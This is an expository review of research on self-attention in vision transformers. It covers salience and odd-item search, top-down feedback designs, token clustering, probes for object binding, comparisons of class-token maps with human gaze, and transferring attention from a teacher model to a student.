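Objects in the photographs vary too much in size for a count of fixations, so Mehrani and Tsotsos instead divided the highest value on the target by the highest value on the distractors. This ratio should be above 1 if the target stands out, but it was below 1 in every layer of every model except later layers of two BEiT models. In most models, the highest value on the background also exceeded the highest value on the target.

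The three BEiT models had the same architecture and size but different training, and they produced very different maps. The failure to highlight the target may therefore depend partly on training rather than on self-attention itself. The study didn't include DINO, CLIP or a masked autoencoder, so its results come mostly from classifiers.

Dedicated salience models also perform poorly on these images. Kotseruba and colleagues tested 20 of them, and on the synthetic images most missed more than half the targets within 25 fixations. The same procedure, applied to records of human fixations on a different set of 51 patterns, found 98% of targets in an average of 13 fixations. On the photographs, the best average target-to-distractor ratio was 1.40. All six leading models that Kotseruba and colleagues list had, on average, higher peaks on the background than on the target. A vision transformer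 that fails on the background measure therefore resembles models built to predict salience. Failure on the target-to-distractor measure is more informative, because the leading dedicated models average above 1 there.

### Whether this output can show selection

If every patch in every head gave all its attention weight to the odd item, attention would be selecting that item perfectly. But every patch would receive the same values, so the attention output would be flat across the image. The target-to-distractor ratio would be 1, and searching the map for the target would do no better than chance.

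The singleton experiment tests one form of priority, whether the model changes the odd item's token more than others. It can't rule out selection through the weights, because the attention output shows the information each patch receives, while selection through the weights concerns which patches the others attend to. Adding up the weight that each patch receives from all queries could measure this selection.

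Averaging the channels can also hide a difference between the target and the distractors. If one channel gives 1 on a red target and 0 on green distractors, and another gives 0 on the target and 1 on the distractors, each channel separates them perfectly, but the average is 0.5 everywhere. Negative outputs are also a problem, because a large negative value changes a token as much as a large positive one but lowers its apparent salience. Using the length of each patch's output vector would avoid the problem with negative values, but it would not separate the target from the distractors in this example, since both vectors have length 1.

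The study also left out the class token. Attention could select the odd item for that token, and so for the prediction, without adding anything unusual to the item's own patches. Maps of the class token's weights would test this selection more directly, though they have their own difficulties, including how well they match human gaze.

Mehrani and Tsotsos repeated the search on maps made from the tokens after the residual connection had added the attention output to them. These feature maps generally beat chance and performed about as well as convolution-based salience models. The target was therefore easier to find in these tokens than in the attention output alone. This supports their claim that the attention module isn't responsible for marking salient items, at least in an averaged map.

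A poor salience map also doesn't mean that a model lacks information about the odd item. *Vision-Language Models Can't See the Obvious* (Dahou, Huynh and colleagues, 2025) tested models that take both images and text on the same two image sets, asking them to name the feature that set the odd item apart. On the synthetic images, Qwen2-VL-72B, a 2024 model, achieved an F1 score of 88.8 out of 100 without being given any examples. F1 combines the share of the model's answers that are correct with the share of true features it finds, and always giving the same answer would score about 17 here. On the photographs, where several features could differ at once and there were seven options to choose from, Qwen2-VL-72B scored 41.6 and GPT-4o scored 47.6.

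These scores come from other models, and the task was to name a difference rather than locate it. A language model after the image encoder may also do much of the comparing. Still, the scores suggest that transformer-based systems can use a difference in colour, size or orientation whether or not the averaged attention output highlights it.

### Adding feedback and goals

The argument from feedback doesn't depend on the salience experiment. Mehrani and Tsotsos wrote in their March 2023 preprint that attention in a model without feedback "will not" have the same effects as human attention, and they changed this to "cannot" in the version published in June.

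The stronger wording holds only for models whose sole input is the image. Other models can also receive a goal as input, for example as text tokens alongside the patch tokens. A patch query can then match a key from the question "What colour is the dog?", so the question can influence attention without any feedback. Shi, Darrell and Wang (2023) mention such models in *Top-Down Visual Attention from Analysis by Synthesis* but consider them inferior to a design with feedback.

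Their own model, AbSViT, is based on the idea that perception combines the image with a prior expectation about what caused it. It processes each image twice. After an ordinary forward pass, the model compares every output token zᵢ with a vector ξ that represents the goal, such as a sentence or an object class. It rescales the tokens by their similarity to this goal:

zᵢ → α · sim(ξ, zᵢ) · zᵢ

Here sim is the cosine similarity, with negative values set to 0, and α controls the strength of the feedback. Linear layers send the rescaled tokens back to every attention module as a top-down signal T. In the second pass, each module computes

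softmax(QKᵀ/√d)(V + T)

The signal changes the values but not the queries or keys of the module that receives it, so the first layer's attention weights are identical in both passes. The weights can change only in later layers, where the queries and keys come from altered tokens. When Shi and colleagues also added the signal to the queries and keys, a tiny version's ImageNet accuracy fell from 74.1% to 73.3%.

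One test of whether the goal controlled what the model highlighted used two ImageNet photographs placed side by side. Without a goal, both objects stood out and the classifier was split between them. With one object's class as the goal, the output tokens for that object became stronger and the classification shifted towards it.

The test used α = 10. At the default value of 1, top-down attention was weak, which Shi and colleagues attribute to training on ImageNet photographs that mostly contain one object and have no accompanying goal. The gains on standard tasks were modest. Accuracy on questions about images rose from 67.9% to 68.7%, and ImageNet accuracy for the Base size rose from 80.8% to 81.0%, with more than twice the computation.

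Shi and colleagues agree with Mehrani and Tsotsos that ordinary self-attention lacks top-down control, but they describe it as highlighting all the salient objects in an image, which Mehrani and Tsotsos did not find in their singleton experiment. The disagreement may come partly from the images, since a dog in a photograph can stand out from its background without being the odd item among similar objects.

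Their theory also treats grouping and selection as two steps of one process, in which the visual system first groups features into objects and then selects some objects while suppressing others. In their mathematical account, a sparsity penalty produces the selection by making the objects compete. Plain self-attention has no such penalty, which would make it closer to grouping than to full attention, as Mehrani and Tsotsos claim. But this account assumes, among other things, that queries and keys use the same projection, and in trained heads the two projections often differ.

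Morgan, Albanna and Herman (2025), in *A recurrent vision transformer shows signatures of primate visual attention*, used a small model in which a memory of earlier images feeds back into the attention module by multiplying the queries, keys and values. The model viewed a sequence of seven images, each divided into four patches. A cue first indicated where a change was likely, then disappeared. Four striped patterns followed, and in half the trials one of them rotated. The model had to report any change and learned from rewards alone.

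When the cue was fully reliable during training, the model detected about 50% of 10-degree rotations at the cued place and about 15% elsewhere. Attention stayed on the cued place while the screen was blank, spread out when the patterns appeared, and returned there shortly before the change was due. Directly raising the attention weight on one place at the moment of change affected how often the model reported a change, but raising it during the cue had little effect.

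This intervention provides causal evidence that the grouping and singleton experiments lack, though only for a model with four patches and a very simple task. Morgan and colleagues also trained two versions of the model on correct answers instead of rewards. Both performed reasonably well, but they detected changes equally well whether or not the cue was reliable, despite having the same feedback from memory.

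## How patches of one object come to be grouped

Grouping may build up over many layers, so one layer's attention output can't show whether all the patches of a dog end up resembling one another. Mathematical models of repeated averaging show how such grouping could develop, and tests on trained models show how well the final tokens separate one object from another.

### What repeated averaging does

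Suppose two tokens are single numbers, 1 and 0, and at every step, each token becomes 90% of its own value plus 10% of the other's. After one step they are 0.9 and 0.1, a difference of 0.8. Every further step multiplies the difference by 0.8, so after five steps it is 0.33, and both tokens are approaching 0.5.

With more tokens, the weights determine which ones merge first. Suppose two dog patches have the values 1 and 0.8, and two grass patches have the values 0.2 and 0. Each patch gives 45% of its weight to each patch of its own kind, including itself, and 5% to each patch of the other kind. After one step, both dog patches are at 0.82 and both grass patches are at 0.18. The difference within each pair is gone, but the gap between the pairs' averages has only shrunk from 0.8 to 0.64. More steps would close this gap too, but a network has a limited number of layers and can end while the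 groups are still separate.

The residual connection slows the merging. In the two-token example, adding the averages to the old values gives 1.9 and 0.1 after the first step. Halving both numbers to undo the overall growth gives 0.95 and 0.05, a difference of 0.9. After five steps the difference is 0.59, compared with 0.33 without the connection.

The feed-forward module can enlarge a difference again. For example, a unit that switches on above 0.5 responds to a token at 0.6 but not to one at 0.4. The module applies the same function to every token, though, so it can't separate two tokens that have become identical. These examples also use the tokens themselves as values, whereas a trained value matrix can push tokens apart.

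### Clusters in simplified transformers

Geshkovski, Letrouit and colleagues (2023), in *The emergence of clusters in self-attention dynamics*, proved that a simplified transformer produces clusters. They treated depth as time and tokens as particles that move according to

rate of change of xᵢ = Σⱼ Pᵢⱼ V xⱼ

Here Pᵢⱼ is the attention weight from token i to token j, and V is the value matrix. The model keeps the residual connection but has only one head and no feed-forward module or layer normalisation. It uses the same weight matrices at every depth. Tokens can grow without limit in this model, so the theorems describe rescaled tokens.

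In the simplest case, V is the identity matrix and the query-key matrix M is positive definite, so every token has a positive score with itself. Each rescaled token then approaches either zero or the boundary of a polytope, a flat-faced solid whose shape depends on the initial tokens. In simulations, the tokens gathered at the corners, and there were usually far fewer corners than tokens. Geshkovski and colleagues call the tokens at the corners leaders because they attract the rest.

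A more realistic V stretches one direction more than any other. If its largest eigenvalue is positive and unique, and M gives a positive score along that direction, the tokens approach at most three parallel hyperplanes, so they form groups along one direction but can still differ along the others. If V is instead the negative identity and M is the identity, all tokens collapse to a single point.

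Trained vision transformers don't meet all these conditions. In ViT-B/16, M is a 768 × 768 matrix with at most 64 nonzero singular values, so it can't be positive definite. That condition may not matter much, since clusters also formed in simulations with random query-key matrices. The value matrix matters more, and Geshkovski and colleagues don't expect clustering if its leading eigenvalue is complex. They found clusters in simulations with a simple feed-forward step, but they have no proof for that case or for several heads.

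In *A mathematical perspective on Transformers* (2023), the same researchers added a form of layer normalisation that keeps every token at length 1. The tokens quickly formed a few clusters, which then merged in pairs much more slowly until one remained. The researchers also examined ALBERT, a trained language model that reuses the same weights in every layer. The tokens from one Wikipedia paragraph grew more alike over the model's 24 layers, and more so when the researchers ran it for 48. *Dynamic metastability in the self-attention model* (2024) cites a later proof that clustering is stable when the initial tokens or the parameters change.

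How patches are grouped also depends on how sharply attention focuses. In the minimal model of *Clustered Attractor Manifolds and Dynamical Condensation in Self-Attention* (2026), broad attention erases the differences between tokens, while attention above a certain sharpness produces many small clusters. Similarly, in the four-patch example, all four patches would reach 0.5 in one step if each spread its weight evenly.

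None of these theorems implies that a cluster corresponds to an object. A red car and a red boat could merge into one cluster because both are red, and two halves of one dog could stay in separate clusters. Self-attention also doesn't require each patch to belong to only one group. In *Perceptual Group Tokenizer*, by contrast, the group tokens compete for each patch. The model has no self-attention, yet a linear classifier on its features reached 80.3% accuracy on ImageNet.

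### Smoothing in trained vision transformers

Park and Kim (2022), in *How Do Vision Transformers Work?*, looked for averaging in trained models. They treated each layer's tokens as an image and split it into spatial frequencies, from low (values that change slowly across the image) to high (values that change from one patch to the next). On ImageNet photographs, attention modules almost always reduced the high frequencies relative to the lowest one, and feed-forward modules increased them. Attention also tended to reduce the variance between patches, while feed-forward modules raised it.

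The variance nevertheless tended to grow with depth, so the tokens in these models did not collapse to a single point. *Anti-Oversmoothing in Deep Vision Transformers via the Fourier Domain Analysis* (2022) argues that multiple attention heads, feed-forward modules and residual connections can only slow the smoothing, because they amplify low and high frequencies by the same factor. However, Park and Kim measured trained feed-forward modules and found that they amplified high frequencies more than low ones.

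In the first layers, attention increased the high frequencies instead of reducing them. This is surprising because Pan and colleagues found that heads in early layers have the strongest tendency to match similar patches, and averaging over similar patches shouldn't by itself sharpen the contrast between neighbours. The value matrices may be responsible for this increase.

Smoothing also does not establish that attention groups patches by object, since a plain blur reduces high frequencies too, and it mixes the edge of a dog with the grass behind it. Attention differs from a blur because its weights depend on the image, and Park and Kim consider this dependence more important than its long range. When they restricted each patch's attention to a 5 by 5 neighbourhood, a ViT classified the small images of the CIFAR-100 dataset better than one with global attention. But measurements of frequency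 and variance do not show whether attention averages patches within an object or across its outline.

### A probe for "same object"

Li, Salehi and colleagues tested this directly in *Does Object Binding Naturally Emerge in Large Pretrained Vision Transformers?*. They trained a probe, a small classifier that reads the tokens of a model without changing the model, to decide whether two patches belong to the same object:

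probability of same object = sigmoid(xᵀWy + b)

The sigmoid turns any number into a probability. W is a learned symmetric matrix and b a learned constant, so the probe has the same form as a query-key score. Each layer has its own probe, trained on scenes from ADE20K.

Most pairs of patches in these scenes belong to different objects, so always answering "different" is right 72.6% of the time. The best layer of DINOv2-Large reached 90.2%, which removes nearly two thirds of the baseline's errors. The other models did less well:

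| Model | Highest accuracy | Depth of the best layer (0 = first, 1 = last) |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv2-Small | 86.7% | 1.00 |
| DINOv2-Base | 87.5% | 0.82 |
| DINOv2-Large | 90.2% | 0.78 |
| DINOv2-Giant | 88.8% | 0.77 |
| Supervised ViT-L | 84.2% | 0.39 |
| CLIP ViT-L | 82.9% | 0.65 |
| MAE ViT-L | 76.3% | 0.13 |

MAE's lead of 3.7 points over the baseline makes its result look stronger than it is. A simpler baseline, which answers "same" whenever two patch embeddings are closer than a learned threshold, reached 77.2%.

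A linear probe performed much worse than the quadratic one. Li and colleagues connect this with the quadratic form of self-attention, but a linear probe would struggle in any model because it scores each patch separately and adds the two scores. Its score for a dog patch and a grass patch therefore lies exactly halfway between its scores for two dog patches and for two grass patches, so it can never score the mixed pair below both matching pairs.

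The quadratic probe beat a class-based probe, which predicts the object class of each patch and then checks whether its predictions for two patches agree. This suggests that the tokens carry more than class labels.

An image built to distinguish individual objects from classes contained two identical red cars, a red car of another make and a red boat. The probe's predictions for DINOv2-Large grouped patches by similar surface in early layers and by individual object in the middle layers. In later layers, they increasingly grouped all the red cars together as one object.

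A model can distinguish identical cars only by their position. If two patches have the same content and the same position vector, they have the same query, key and value, so attention gives them the same output. In DINOv2-Large, a patch's coordinates became markedly harder to recover from its token around layer 21, which fits the late merging of the cars. The researchers suggest that the model discards position information once it is no longer useful.

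Accuracy on ADE20K peaked at layer 18 of 24, later than the middle layers, possibly because most pairs of different objects in ordinary scenes also differ in class, so grouping by class still separates them. The evidence that individual objects merge comes mainly from constructed images with identical cars, but the probe was trained on ordinary scenes.

### Whether attention uses the signal

Li and colleagues claim that the same-object signal guides attention. To test this, they correlated the probe's scores in one layer with the attention weights in the next, using an image of two identical cars and a boat. The two middle-layer examples they show had correlations of 0.163 and 0.201.

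Correlations of this size account for only about 3% and 4% of the variance. They are statistically significant, but an image with 1,369 patches has nearly 1.9 million ordered pairs, so even a tiny correlation could be significant. They also don't show causation. Neighbouring patches tend to belong to the same object, so a head that attends to neighbours for any other reason would also produce a positive correlation.

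However, a linear correlation may understate the link, because a few large weights can dominate it. Li and colleagues also don't expect a close match, since attention has other functions. A further test counts against a strong version of their claim. When they used the next layer's own query and key matrices as the probe and trained only a constant, the probe recovered object membership less well than the learned W did. The tokens therefore contain information about objects that these matrices don't fully use.

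The researchers also used the probe to isolate the part of each token that carries object membership in layer 18 of DINOv2-Large, then shuffled these parts among the patches of an image. They measured the effect on segmentation, the task of outlining regions, using mean intersection over union (mIoU). This measure divides the overlap between a predicted and a true region by the total area they cover, then averages the results.

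| Share of patches shuffled | Segmentation by class (mIoU) | Segmentation by individual object (mIoU) | DINO training loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.1 | 35.1 | 0.618 |
| Half | 41.0 | 31.4 | 0.659 |
| All | 39.2 | 28.2 | 0.675 |

Shuffling lowered the score for individual objects more than the score for classes, as expected if the shuffled part separates individual objects. In a second test, the researchers used the correct outlines to give every patch of an object that object's average signal. This raised the score for individual objects from 35.1 to 37.0 but slightly lowered the score for classes, from 44.1 to 43.6.

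The intervention shows that the shuffled part of the tokens is useful, but not that it is useful because it encodes object membership. The probe may also pick up colour, class or position, and shuffling would scramble those too. Shuffling a random part of the same size would give a fairer comparison. Li and colleagues acknowledge that they assume a clean split between features and object membership, and that they have not established a causal link between object binding and task performance. The test measures the segmentation score and the training loss, so it gives little evidence about whether later attention weights follow the signal.

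### The two-dot test

*Human-like Object Grouping in Self-supervised Vision Transformers* (Adeli, Ahn and colleagues, 2026) compares models with people. In the experiment, 72 students saw photographs with two flickering dots, one at the centre and one further out, and judged whether both dots lay on the same object. Each of 255 photographs had four versions, with the outer dot near or far and on the same object or another one, for a total of 1,020 trials. The distances were the same for "same" and "different" trials, so the students couldn't work out the answer from distance alone.

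The students were right 90% of the time. They answered faster when both dots lay on one object. A greater distance between the dots slowed them down on these trials, but made little difference when the dots lay on different objects.

For each model, the researchers trained a small two-layer network to answer "same" or "different" from the last layer's features at the two dots. They trained it on about 30,000 other trials, then tested it on the 1,020. The correct answer is "same" in half the trials, so guessing would score 50%.

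| Model | Training | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv3 ViT-B | Self-supervised, large dataset | 91.9% |
| DINOv2 ViT-B | Self-supervised, large dataset | 89.0% |
| DINOv3 ConvNext-B | Distilled from a DINOv3 transformer | 86.7% |
| MAE ViT-B | Self-supervised | 80.7% |
| DINO ViT-B | Self-supervised | 76.5% |
| ViT-B, ImageNet-21k | Supervised, large dataset | 72.2% |
| ViT-B, ImageNet-1k | Supervised | 70.6% |
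| ConvNext-B, ImageNet-21k | Supervised, large dataset | 67.4% |
| ConvNext-B, ImageNet-1k | Supervised | 60.0% |

DINOv3 scored slightly above the students' average, but its readout was trained on thousands of labelled examples. The students had 32 practice trials and were told to answer quickly.

ConvNext, a convolutional network without self-attention, beat both supervised vision transformers by more than 14 points when distilled from DINOv3. Self-attention is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for strong object grouping in the features, although this ConvNext learned from a transformer.

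The researchers also trained readouts to predict how long the students took on each trial. When the students were split at random into two halves, the halves' average times correlated only moderately, at 0.42. With that correlation as the ceiling, DINOv3's predictions reached 83% of it, MAE's 74%, DINO's 71% and those of the two supervised ViTs 59%.

### Affinity maps and the Gram matrix

Adeli and colleagues scored the affinity map of the patch under the central dot by lowering a threshold step by step and recording how much of the object, and how much of everything else, lay above it. The area under the resulting curve (AUC) is 1 if every patch on the object is more similar to the central patch than any patch outside the object, and 0.5 if similarity separates the object's patches from the rest no better than chance. Models with a higher AUC tended to predict people's reaction times better,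 with a rank correlation of 0.95 across the nine models. But nine is a small sample, and several of the models are closely related.

Collecting the affinity maps of all patches gives the Gram matrix, a table of the similarity between every pair of patches:

Gᵢⱼ = cosine similarity of patch i and patch j

For a 14 by 14 grid of patches, the pairwise similarities form a 196 by 196 table. It can look like an attention matrix without the class token, but it is symmetric and its rows don't sum to 1. If the patches of each object are alike, bright blocks appear in the table.

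To test whether this structure matters, the researchers fine-tuned the last block of four supervised models. Each model kept training on ImageNet labels while also learning to reproduce DINOv3's Gram matrix. Accuracy on the two-dot task rose by about 8 to 18 percentage points, with larger gains in the transformers than in the convolutional networks. The two ViTs also got better at predicting reaction times, improving from 59% of the ceiling to 72% and 70%. ImageNet accuracy matched that of models fine-tuned the same way without the Gram matrix.

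In a control experiment, two supervised ViTs learned to match DINOv3's class token, which summarizes the whole image, instead of its Gram matrix. Their predictions of reaction times didn't improve. The control doesn't show that only the Gram matrix works, because copying DINOv3's patch features directly might work as well. Still, the Gram matrix experiment is stronger evidence than the correlation across models, because it changed the similarity between patches and grouping improved.

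An earlier version of the study, *Affinity-based Attention in Self-supervised Transformers Predicts Dynamics of Object Grouping in Humans*, used affinity to simulate grouping step by step. Starting at the central dot, the simulation added adjoining patches whose affinity with the growing region exceeded a threshold, then lowered the threshold and repeated the process. The study used the number of steps needed to reach the outer dot to predict reaction time. The simulation reproduced the effect of distance within an object but also predicted an effect of distance between objects, which people didn't show. The best correlation between the predictions and people's reaction times was 0.25.

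### Why the masked autoencoder changes rank

The same-object probe and the two-dot test disagree about supervised models. The supervised ViT beats MAE by about 8 points in the probe, but MAE beats the supervised ViTs by 8 to 10 points in the two-dot test. The results for self-supervised models are compatible. Both studies place DINOv2 well above MAE. MAE comes last in the probe but beats the original DINO in the two-dot test, which is consistent because Li and colleagues didn't include the original DINO in their probe.

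The studies use different layers. Li and colleagues report each model's best layer, which is well before the middle for the supervised ViT, whereas Adeli and colleagues always use the last. A model trained on labels may lose detail about individual patches by the last layer, while MAE's tokens must still support reconstructing each patch. The difference in layers probably isn't the whole explanation, since the supervised ViT's accuracy in the probe study changed little from layer to layer.

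The readouts also differ. The quadratic probe compares two tokens through a single matrix, while the two-layer network can combine their features nonlinearly. MAE's tokens may hold information about objects in a form that only the network can use. Yet the earlier two-dot study ranked MAE above DINO without any trained readout, using affinity maps made from the queries, keys or values of the last layer. MAE's best AUC was 0.850, compared with 0.800 for DINO with the same patch size and 0.877 for the Base size of DINOv2. The later version used the full token features and describes MAE's maps as less centred on objects than the DINO models' maps. MAE's rank therefore depends on which vectors are compared, even within the last layer.

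The accuracies aren't comparable either. On ADE20K, 76.3% is only 3.7 points above the score from always answering "different", while on the two-dot task, 80.7% is about 31 points above guessing. The probe study used Large models and sampled patches from whole scenes, including the background, while the two-dot study used Base models and placed both dots on objects.

The two-dot results allow a fairer comparison of training methods if we look only at the three ViT-B models trained without a large dataset. MAE scored 80.7%, DINO 76.5% and the supervised model 70.6%, so both self-supervised methods did better than supervised training. More labelled data added less than 2 points to the supervised score. DINOv2 scored 12.5 points higher than DINO, but the two differ in both training data and training method, so this comparison can't show how much each contributed.

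## Which regions the class token attends to

If attention selects important regions, the class token is the best place to look for evidence of this. A dog patch that attends to other dog patches may only be matching similar content, but the class token has no patch content to match. A classifier also bases its prediction on the class token, so the token's attention weights should favour the regions that matter for that prediction.

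The class token starts out identical for every image, so its first-layer attention maps differ between images only because the keys differ. From the second layer on, its query also reflects information the token gathered in earlier layers, so signs of a dog picked up in one layer can increase its attention to dog patches in later layers.

Researchers use class-token maps to support three different claims. The first is that the map outlines an object, which they can check against a hand-drawn outline. The second is that the map matches where people look, which they can test with eye-tracking data. The third is that the model's output depends on the highlighted regions, which they can test by changing the input or the model and measuring the effect. Each claim can be true without the others. In a photograph labelled "bow tie", for example, people may look at the wearer's face while the classifier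 depends on the tie.

### Object outlines in DINO's last layer

Caron and colleagues reported in 2021 that class-token maps from DINO's last layer followed the outlines of objects, although the model was trained without labels or outlines. Different heads highlighted different objects or parts, including a small flag and partly hidden bushes. The maps were unusually detailed because 8-pixel patches on a 480-pixel image give a 60 by 60 grid instead of the usual 14 by 14.

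To measure the effect, the researchers turned each map into a mask by keeping the highest-weighted patches until they held 60% of the total weight. They then calculated the Jaccard similarity between the mask and the object's true region, which is the area the two share divided by the total area they cover together. Suppose five patches have weights of 0.4, 0.25, 0.15, 0.1 and 0.1, and the object covers the first three. The mask keeps the first two patches, which hold 0.65 of the weight, so the similarity is 2/3.

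The results in the table are percentages for PASCAL VOC 2012, a set of photographs with outlined objects. ViT-S is a smaller model with six heads per layer.

| Model | Untrained | Supervised | DINO |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S, 16-pixel patches | 22.0 | 27.3 | 45.9 |
| ViT-S, 8-pixel patches | 21.8 | 23.7 | 44.7 |

The supervised models scored only slightly better than untrained ones, while DINO scored about twice as high. The threshold is uncertain because the main text gives 60% and the appendix gives 80% for the same 16-pixel results.

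The score also doesn't measure how much weight falls on the object. With a 60% threshold, a map that spreads all its weight evenly over a dog scores 0.6, because the mask keeps only 60% of the dog. A map with 60% of its weight on the dog and the rest spread thinly over a large lawn scores 1.

The result isn't specific to DINO. In the appendix, three other self-supervised methods that compare different views of an image score 46.3 (MoCo-v2), 47.8 (BYOL) and 46.8 (SwAV). DINO scored 45.1 without its small crops, so the effect doesn't depend on them. Its attention to objects could still come from matching crops that contain the same main object, since the large crops usually contain it too.

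### Other layers and later models

*Teaching Matters* (2022) applied the 60% threshold to every layer and reported the best head in each. MoCo, MAE and BEiT all produced masks comparable to DINO's. MAE and BEiT don't train by matching different views of an image, so such matching isn't necessary for good masks either. Their training also makes no prediction from the class token, so a good mask doesn't show that the token attends to the object because doing so helps a prediction.

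Supervised models and CLIP produced much worse masks than self-supervised models in late layers, but the gap was smaller in early and middle layers. Caron's comparison therefore exaggerates the difference between training methods because it uses only the last layer.

The study also averaged the attention maps of all the patch tokens, and the resulting masks were about as good as the class token's. This average can outline a dog through selection, where every patch attends to the dog, or through grouping, where the dog's patches attend to one another and the other patches spread their attention widely.

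Newer models don't necessarily have better attention maps. Qin, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Transfer Is Not Universally Effective for Vision Transformers*, measured how well the last layer's attention located objects in 2,000 ImageNet photographs with hand-drawn boxes. Among Base-size models, DINO scored 79.9 out of 100, DINOv2 69.8, CLIP 68.9 and DeiT 51.6. But DINOv2's patch features separate objects much better than DINO's in the two-dot test, so a model whose features separate objects well doesn't necessarily have a good attention map.

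Isolated bright spots may contribute to this difference. *Training Vision Transformers to Focus* (2026) averaged attention maps over ImageNet's validation images and found such spots in DINOv2, CLIP and DeiT III, a later version of DeiT.

### Comparison with human gaze

*Emergence of human-like attention and distinct head clusters in self-supervised vision transformers* (Yamamoto, Akahoshi and Kitazawa, 2025) compared class-token maps with eye-tracking records from two earlier studies. In one, 104 adults and children, half of them with autism, watched 77 seconds of television and film clips showing people. In the other, 63 adults watched clips from dramas, cartoons and nature films.

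The researchers trained 36 small ViTs with 4, 8 or 12 layers on ImageNet, half with DINO and half with labels. They fed the models the videos one frame at a time. For each head, they smoothed the class-token map and treated its highest point as the head's gaze. They then took the median distance over the video between each model's gaze and each person's, and used these distances to estimate how far the model was from the typical human pattern.

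Only the 12-layer DINO models came as close to this pattern as adults without autism, with no significant difference between them (p = 0.10). The supervised models were significantly further from it at every depth. These results use each model's five best heads, out of 72 in a 12-layer model. Choosing the best heads makes any model look more human, but the supervised models' heads were chosen the same way, so the comparison between training methods is still fair.

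In the 12-layer DINO models, the match was best around layers 8 and 9 and declined towards the last layer. The researchers grouped the 144 heads from the two most human-like layers of each 8-layer and 12-layer DINO model by the similarity of their maps. Three groups emerged:

- 24 heads concentrated on faces, especially the main character's, and were closest to human gaze.
- 92 heads spread their weight over whole people or animals, with sharp edges.
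- 28 heads mainly attended to the background.

The face heads are the best evidence for selection, since they favoured one face even when several were visible. But they make up only a sixth of the heads in these layers. The other heads give the class token information from whole figures and the background, so it also draws on places where people don't look.

Even the face heads attended to scenes differently from people. Their attention was on faces about 92% of the time, compared with 65% for adults without autism, and it was on the mouth far more often. In a scene with two boys talking, adults switched between the boys four times, while the face heads' attention mostly stayed on one of them. The models processed each frame separately, so they couldn't use motion, which helps people follow a conversation.

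The match also weakened for cartoons, and weakened further for nature films without people. In the nature films, a traditional salience model based on features such as colour and orientation came closer to human gaze than it had elsewhere. Much of the resemblance may therefore come from a shared bias toward faces.

Yamamoto and colleagues suggest that DINO learned this preference because nearly half of ImageNet's images contain a human or animal face. A yes-or-no feature is most informative when half the images have it. But the supervised models were trained on the same images and were much less human-like, so the frequency of faces can't be the whole explanation.

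### Odd items and top-down control

Yamamoto and colleagues also showed the models artificial patterns in which one item differed from the rest in colour, size, shape or orientation. The face heads and the heads that normally covered whole figures both highlighted the odd item. The face heads even highlighted a square that differed only in the direction of its hatching, which the traditional salience model missed.

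This seems to contradict the singleton experiment by Mehrani and Tsotsos, but they used the averaged attention output of models other than DINO, while Yamamoto's group used the class token's attention weights in selected groups of DINO heads. The newer result also comes from five example patterns rather than thousands of images. It shows that some class-token maps can highlight an odd item, but it doesn't show whether the difference is due to DINO's training or to the use of weights instead of outputs.

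The two groups also disagree about top-down attention. Yamamoto and colleagues argue that the class token provides it, because the token sends a query to all the patches and receives their values. A query based on earlier evidence can guide what the token gathers next, but it doesn't provide the feedback to earlier layers that Mehrani and Tsotsos say is missing. Yamamoto's group replies that human top-down attention may not need to reach the earliest visual areas either.

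### What a student gains from a teacher's attention

Li, Tian and colleagues (2024), in *On the Surprising Effectiveness of Attention Transfer for Vision Transformers*, tested whether a pretrained attention pattern is useful without the pretrained features. They gave the attention weights of a pretrained teacher to an untrained student, which then learned to classify ImageNet photographs.

The experiments transferred attention from a teacher model to a student in two ways. In attention copy, both models process the same image, and the student uses the teacher's attention weights in every head and layer. It learns everything else from scratch, including its value matrices and feed-forward modules. In attention distillation, the student computes its own attention weights, and training penalises differences between them and the teacher's. After training, the student can run without the teacher.

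The main experiment used ViT-L, a 24-layer model, with MAE as the teacher:

| What the model receives | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|
| Attention copied from an untrained teacher | 72.7% |
| Nothing (training from scratch) | 83.0% |
| Attention copied from MAE | 85.1% |
| Attention copied from MAE after fine-tuning on labels | 85.6% |
| Attention distilled from MAE | 85.7% |
| All of MAE's weights, then fine-tuned | 85.7% |

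Copying MAE's attention into the student gave 78% of the benefit of fine-tuning the whole model, and distilling that attention gave the full benefit. Using an untrained teacher's attention made the student much worse, so the particular pattern matters. This evidence is causal, unlike the overlap of attention with outlines or human gaze.

The distilled student's features were no more similar to the fine-tuned MAE's than an independently trained model's were. Averaging the student's predictions with the fine-tuned model's raised accuracy to 86.3%, which suggests that the two models make partly different mistakes.

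Attention copy may give the student more than routes for information, because the weights depend on the image. If a head's weights outline a bird, the student could learn the bird's shape from the pattern. This objection applies less to distillation, because the trained student has to compute its own weights from the image.

Later layers contributed more than early ones: copying only the last 15 of the 24 layers gave nearly the full benefit. Other parts of the attention module were also useful. Copying only the teacher's queries produced 85.6% accuracy, slightly more than copying the attention weights, and copying only its values produced 84.4%, still above training from scratch.

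### Where attention transfer fails

The benefit depends on the teacher and the size of the model. With DINO as the teacher, a Base-size student reached 82.3% by copying and 82.8% by distillation, compared with 82.5% from scratch. DINO's attention brought little or no improvement here, despite its clear outlines. Copying from MoCo-v3 into a ViT-L gave 82.5%, also slightly below training from scratch. These figures don't support Li and colleagues' conclusion that copying gives most of the benefit of every pretraining method they tested.

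Transfer also works less well when the teacher was trained on different images from the student. With an MAE teacher trained on COCO, a collection of everyday scenes, copying gave 83.1% on ImageNet, while fine-tuning gave 85.2%. With an ImageNet-trained MAE teacher and students trained to recognise species in iNaturalist 2017, distillation reached 69.3% and fine-tuning 75.9%, compared with 49.7% for training from scratch.

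Qin and colleagues tested 20 teachers from 11 model families. Teachers from seven families, including DINO, MAE and DeiT, helped the student. Students taught by the other four (DINOv2, DINOv2 with registers, CLIP and BEiTv2) did worse than a student trained from scratch, by up to 5.1 percentage points. Most of the experiments lasted only 20 epochs (passes through the training images), but the split remained after 100.

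DINO's attention helped much more in these short experiments. A small student reached 75.1% with distillation and 63.1% when trained from scratch. Part of the benefit may therefore be faster learning, which matters less in longer training runs.

Qin and colleagues traced the failures to differences in architecture. DINOv2 scales each module's output by learned factors, CLIP has an extra normalisation step before its first layer, and BEiTv2 uses similar scaling and adds position-dependent terms to the query-key scores. The standard student had none of these components. When the researchers added the missing ones with untrained parameters, all four families helped. The components alone lowered accuracy by 2 to 3 points when the student trained from scratch.

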